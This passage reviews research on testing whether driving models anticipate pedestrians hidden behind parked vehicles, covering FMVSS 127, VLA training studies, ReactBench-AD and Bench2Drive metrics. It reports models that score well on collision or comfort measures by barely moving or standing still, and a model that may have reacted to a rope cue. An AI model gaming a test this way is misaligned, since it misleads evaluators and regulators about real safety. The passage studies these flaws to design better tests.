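The planner also has to respond in proportion to the risk. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) gives a VLM written rules that fit the scene, including one that another driver's unexplained braking may mean an unseen object is crossing. In the paper's example of a hidden pedestrian, the model applied this rule and decided to brake hard. Braking hard was right here, but doing so every time another driver slows for no visible reason would endanger the traffic behind.

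*LANTERN* (2026) tested the last step, whether a driving model acts on a warning, in a closed-loop simulation. A cyclist rode out from behind a parked bus at 4.5 m/s, a type of event absent from the model's training scenarios. When the model received a written warning that a cyclist was hidden there and about to cross, it responded before the cyclist set off. The warning was accurate and included the location, so the test shows that a driving model can anticipate a hidden person when another source provides that person's location.

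## Tests in which a pedestrian suddenly appears

These tests check how a car responds when a previously hidden pedestrian steps out in front of it. Regulators use dummies on a test track, and researchers also use simulators and edited camera footage. A car can pass some of these tests simply by reacting quickly or barely moving.

### The child dummy in the US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles in the United States. It is meant for crashes in which a driver brakes too little or not at all. The official online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes a test with a child dummy:

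- Two parked cars stand in line to the right of the test car's path, 1 m apart, with a gap of at least 1.15 m between them and the side of the test car.
- The dummy starts 4 m to the right of the middle of the path, 1 m beyond the farther parked car, and crosses at 5 km/h.
- The test car approaches at a set speed between 10 and 50 km/h, in daylight on a dry road.
- To pass, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy.

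The parked cars hide the dummy until it is about 2.3 m from the middle of the test car's path. The dummy needs almost 1.7 s to cover that distance. A car at 50 km/h travels 23 m in that time, but it can stop in less than 21 m with the half-second reaction and 7 m/s² braking assumed earlier. The car can therefore pass the test at every speed used without anticipating anything. If the dummy ran at 10 km/h, like the child in Mobileye's example, the same car could stop in time only if it was travelling at about 21 km/h or less.

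The procedure also gives the car little opportunity to anticipate a pedestrian. From four seconds before the car would reach the dummy, the tester holds the car's speed within 1.6 km/h of the chosen value until the car warns or brakes, so it cannot ease off beside the parked vehicles as a precaution.

FMVSS 127 includes a run with parked cars and no dummy. The test car drives between two parked cars at 80 km/h, and its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration, so a system that slows gently for parked cars still passes. The speed and layout also differ from those of the child test, so the presence of the dummy is not the only difference between the two runs.

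Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also pulls a child dummy out from behind parked cars. According to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a maker of test equipment, the American standard uses higher speeds than Euro NCAP and always requires the car to avoid contact, whereas Euro NCAP does not. That comparison covers the two sets of tests as a whole, not the child scenario.

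The American requirements are not yet in force. An amendment, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in the child scenario, and most manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. It headlined the announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the delay is not final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment.

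NHTSA says cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The child test takes place in daylight at no more than 50 km/h, so neither problem is an obvious reason to postpone it. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. As of spring 2026, a court challenge to the standard had been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

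### The same parked vehicle, with and without a pedestrian

The November 2026 study *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* scores anticipation and reaction separately. It tests three models that turn camera images into a planned path. Two, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, are vision-language-action models, which are VLMs adapted to control a vehicle. The third, LAW, has no language model.

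Its 200 simulated test scenes are the matched pairs described earlier, in which each control scene has the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A rule-based driver demonstrates the right behaviour. In both versions, it slows to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before reaching the parked vehicle. If a pedestrian appears, it brakes half a second later; otherwise it drives on.

The pedestrian comes into view only 4.4 to 8 m ahead. From 4 m/s, the car can stop a metre short of the pedestrian by braking at 1.6 to 5.7 m/s². At 8 m/s (29 km/h), it would travel 4 m before it began to brake. Even if the pedestrian appeared 8 m ahead, it would then have to brake at 8 m/s² to stop just as it reached them. A car at an ordinary city speed therefore cannot rely on reaction alone to stop in time.

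The researchers trained the models for five rounds on similar scenes, each time generating more of the kinds of scene that the model still failed. In the open-loop test, the rule-based driver controls the car while the researchers check the path the model planned. The first column below gives the share of 1,089 of these plans that avoid hitting the pedestrian. The last column compares the distance the model planned in the control with the distance the rule-based driver covers.

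| Model | Collision-free plans | Plans to slow before emergence | Plans a shorter path when the pedestrian appears | Progress in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before → after training | 26.1% → 57.9% | 10.0% → 57.5% | 9.0% → 11.5% | 75.1% → 91.4% |
| ReCogDrive, before → after | 39.0% → 76.5% | 29.7% → 63.1% | 4.5% → 18.5% | 88.4% → 73.3% |
| LAW, before → after | 96.7% → 79.1% | 100% → 87.2% | 3.5% → 55.0% | 11.3% → 87.2% |
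| ReCogDrive, trained without controls | 94.4% | 49.7% | 3.5% | 22.4% |

The untrained LAW would have ranked first if only the scenes with pedestrians had counted, but the control shows that it avoided collisions by hardly moving. ReCogDrive behaved similarly when trained without controls.

This caution barely showed up in the researchers' measure of unnecessary braking. The version trained without controls had a rate of only 5.0%, within the 10% limit they had set for choosing models. The measure compares speeds over only the first half-second of each plan, so it can miss a car that slows to a crawl more gradually. Progress is the better guide to whether a car is too cautious.

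AutoVLA and ReCogDrive mainly learned to slow down before the pedestrian appeared, and improved much less at braking afterwards. But the reaction score is strict, because it uses the first frame in which any part of the pedestrian is visible. In recordings from a test track, where the researchers also counted all later moments, ReCogDrive planned a shorter path about half the time, both before and after training.

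The test doesn't include versions of its scenes without the parked vehicle, so a model that drove at 14 km/h on every street would get full marks for slowing down. The researchers also compared the models' plans with ordinary recorded driving, where AutoVLA's error fell by 13.2% and ReCogDrive's rose by 3.1%. These two models therefore probably did not become slow everywhere, but running the same scenes without the parked vehicle would test this directly.

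### When the model controls the car

In the closed-loop test, each model drives in simulation and makes a new plan every half-second. The researchers also trained the models further in this setting. Each cell shows collisions first, then safe passages, in which the car passes the crossing point without colliding or failing in another way, such as leaving its route.

| Model | Original | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
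|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 35.6% / 59.5% | 74.9% / 22.7% | 12.3% / 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | 43.6% / 15.3% | 9.8% / 42.9% | 4.9% / 85.9% |
| LAW | 0% / 0% | 0% / 22.7% | 1.8% / 42.3% |

The open-loop training more than doubled AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans in the open-loop test, but it also doubled AutoVLA's collisions in the closed-loop test, where AutoVLA drove the car. In the open-loop test, the rule-based driver had already slowed the car before the pedestrian appeared, whereas AutoVLA had to slow the car itself in the closed-loop test.

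The researchers then put three versions of ReCogDrive in a Ford van. In an empty car park, they used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle. Each version made five runs with the dummy and five without it. A run counted as safe if the safety driver did not have to brake.

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe runs | Median speed when the dummy appeared | Speed lost afterwards | Median lowest speed without the dummy |
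|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 0.96 m/s | 3.62 m/s |
| After open-loop training | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 1.71 m/s | 3.91 m/s |
| After closed-loop training | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 3.38 m/s |

The version with four safe runs was already more than 1 m/s slower than the original when the dummy appeared, so it had 3.6 s before reaching the crossing point instead of 1.9 s. It also braked more afterwards, though it never stopped completely.

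The control runs, which had no dummy, make this result harder to interpret. The version that had slowed to 2.87 m/s by the time the dummy appeared typically stayed above 3.9 m/s throughout its control runs. If the parked vehicle alone had made it slow down, it should have slowed as much in those runs, since both kinds of run should look the same to the model until the dummy appears. The difference could be due to chance, or the model could have responded to something present only in the dummy runs, such as the rope or the person pulling it.

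Five runs are also too few for a firm conclusion. If the training had made no difference, a result at least as favourable as four safe runs against one would occur about one time in ten.

### ReactBench-AD: a person already in view

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) test only how models react, so their results help to show which shortcomings anticipation has to make up for. They add a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car to real camera footage, at a point that the car carrying the camera reached 0.5 to 2 s later. Only the object and its shadow differ from the original footage, so any change in a model's plan must come from them.

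The object is already visible in the earlier frames that some of the models receive, so it does not emerge from behind a parked van. The main score also measures only how many more plans are safe when the model can see the object than when it cannot. A model that had already planned to go slowly enough to avoid the object would not improve its score by doing so.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models and two "world-action models", DriveWAM and SimWAM, which are built on video generators. The table shows the gain in safe plans, in percentage points, when the car would reach the object in 2 s.

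| Model and footage | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, Nvidia | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

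Only Nvidia's two Alpamayo models reacted substantially to the pedestrian. They generally did better on Nvidia's own footage, which is closer to their training data, but even in the best case 62% of the plans were unsafe. The other four models reduced the speed of the remaining collisions by less than 2 km/h. When a crossing pedestrian was added, 35% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than 5 cm on average.

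Some collisions with an object half a second away are physically unavoidable, but excluding them barely changed the results. The Alpamayo models generate written reasoning before they plan a path. In the pedestrian tests, this reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing down or stopping, but the planned path did not slow the car enough, so failure to recognise the danger was not the main problem. A text benchmark for hidden hazards would miss the failure to slow enough, because it scores the written answer rather than the driving.

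Training for ordinary driving seems to have made the problem worse. Over three stages of ReCogDrive's training, its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its gain for stationary cars at low speeds fell from 10.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

Just 276 steps of extra training helped a version of ReCogDrive a great deal. The researchers trained only the part of the model that plans the path, using equal numbers of three kinds of scene: an object blocking the path, an object beside the path, and unedited driving. The scenes with an object beside the path kept the model from learning to brake at any sign of editing.

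Averaged over all objects and distances, the gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also reacted better to animals, which were absent from the extra training. Another test used real stationary vehicles and no added objects. The researchers changed only the speed reported to the model, so that a collision seemed imminent. In this test, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. On the original footage, fewer than 1% of plans became at least 20% shorter, so the model had not simply learned to drive slowly.

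Together with the parked-vehicle study, this suggests that developers can train anticipation and reaction largely separately. Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of training in one model and tested it with a pedestrian who emerges from behind a van. The editing method could also help researchers measure anticipation if they added a parked van beside the road instead of a pedestrian in the road. Any slowing would then be a response to the van.

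### Bench2Drive and cars that stand still

The CARLA simulator has ready-made scenarios in which a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked vehicle or another object. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, includes such scenarios among its 220 routes. Each route is designed around one difficult event, and none has a matching route where that event doesn't happen.

The benchmark's main measure, the driving score, rewards a car for completing its route and penalises collisions and traffic violations. The benchmark scores comfort separately. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, its correlation with stationary time was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

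The comfort score divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts those without harsh movement, so every second a car stands still counts as comfortable. Errors in the software, including one that confuses degrees with radians, also make ordinary driving look uncomfortable. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored each stretch of road instead of each second, the correlation fell to 0.06.

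The driving score does not have this flaw. The models UniAD and VAD spent almost half their time stationary and had the two highest comfort scores, but they also had the two lowest driving scores, because a car that gets stuck does not finish its route. Such a car could look good in a paper that reported only comfort and collisions.

Slow driving is harder to penalise than standing still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also tested a car that ignored its sensors and drove at a constant 5 m/s (18 km/h) towards the next point on its route. Although it could neither anticipate nor react, it got a driving score of 48.6 out of 100 on a ten-route subset, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD. Several newer models score above 85 on the full set of routes, so much better driving does earn a higher score, but a middling score is weak evidence of how well a car handles pedestrians.

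The standard software also sometimes replaces the model's steering with a turn towards the next route point, which could cancel a swerve around a pedestrian. Without this override, UniAD's score on the ten routes fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed.

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the CARLA simulator to replay 800 scenes of real traffic recorded at 15 Beijing intersections. Cameras high above the roadside recorded the scenes, so the simulation can include people whom a car at street level would not see. But the recorded pedestrians do not respond to the simulated car. If the car slows down early, a pedestrian may have crossed before it arrives, in which case the test does not show whether the car could have stopped for them.

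### What a test of anticipation needs

The following specification is the author's own synthesis of this evidence, not an official protocol. A tester would run the same car on the same stretch of road in four versions:

1. The open road, with no parked van and no pedestrian.
2. A parked van with nobody behind it.
3. The same van with a further cue, such as a school entrance with children outside, and still nobody behind it.
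4. The same van and cue, with a child who steps out.

The car must choose its own speed, and the tester must record that speed from well before the van comes into view. Suppose a child steps out 6 m ahead of each of four cars, all of which can brake at 7 m/s². The first car reacts in 0.1 s and the others in 0.5 s.

| Car | Speed on the open road | Speed past the van | Speed past the van at the school | Result when the child steps out |
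|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts very fast | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | Stops in time |
| Responds to cues | 30 km/h | 27 km/h | 20 km/h | Stops in time |
| Slows for every van | 30 km/h | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | Stops in time |
| Drives slowly everywhere | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | Stops in time |

The cars' speeds show that only the second and third anticipate, and that only the second adjusts to the school. Counting only collisions would hide these differences, because all four cars would get the same rating. The tester should also vary where and how fast the child steps out. At a distance of 5 m, the first car would hit the child at about 12 km/h, while the other three would just stop in time.

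Versions 3 and 4 must look identical until the child emerges. Testers should hide ropes and helpers, or include them in both versions, and check the car's camera images for anything else that could reveal the child's presence. If the car slows more in version 4 before the child is visible, it has probably responded to such a clue.

Testers need to measure delay separately, using travel time over a fixed distance. Over 30 m with an ordinary van, the car that slows for every van loses 1.8 s, while the car that responds to cues loses 0.4 s. Testers also need to compare each car with an outside standard, because a car that drives slowly everywhere loses no time relative to its own speed on the open road. They could use the speeds of careful human drivers on the same street, or a simulated reference driver that sets its own approach speed.

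They would also need many more than five runs. A car that avoids the child in all five runs could still have a true collision rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 runs and no collisions, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

Finally, testers should weight the collisions and delays in each version of the test by how often that version occurs in traffic. A child may step out in a quarter of the runs on a track but beside only 1 in 10,000 parked vehicles on a real street, so unweighted totals would make the delay look far too small. Testers should also publish the harm avoided and the time lost separately, so that regulators can decide how much delay is acceptable.
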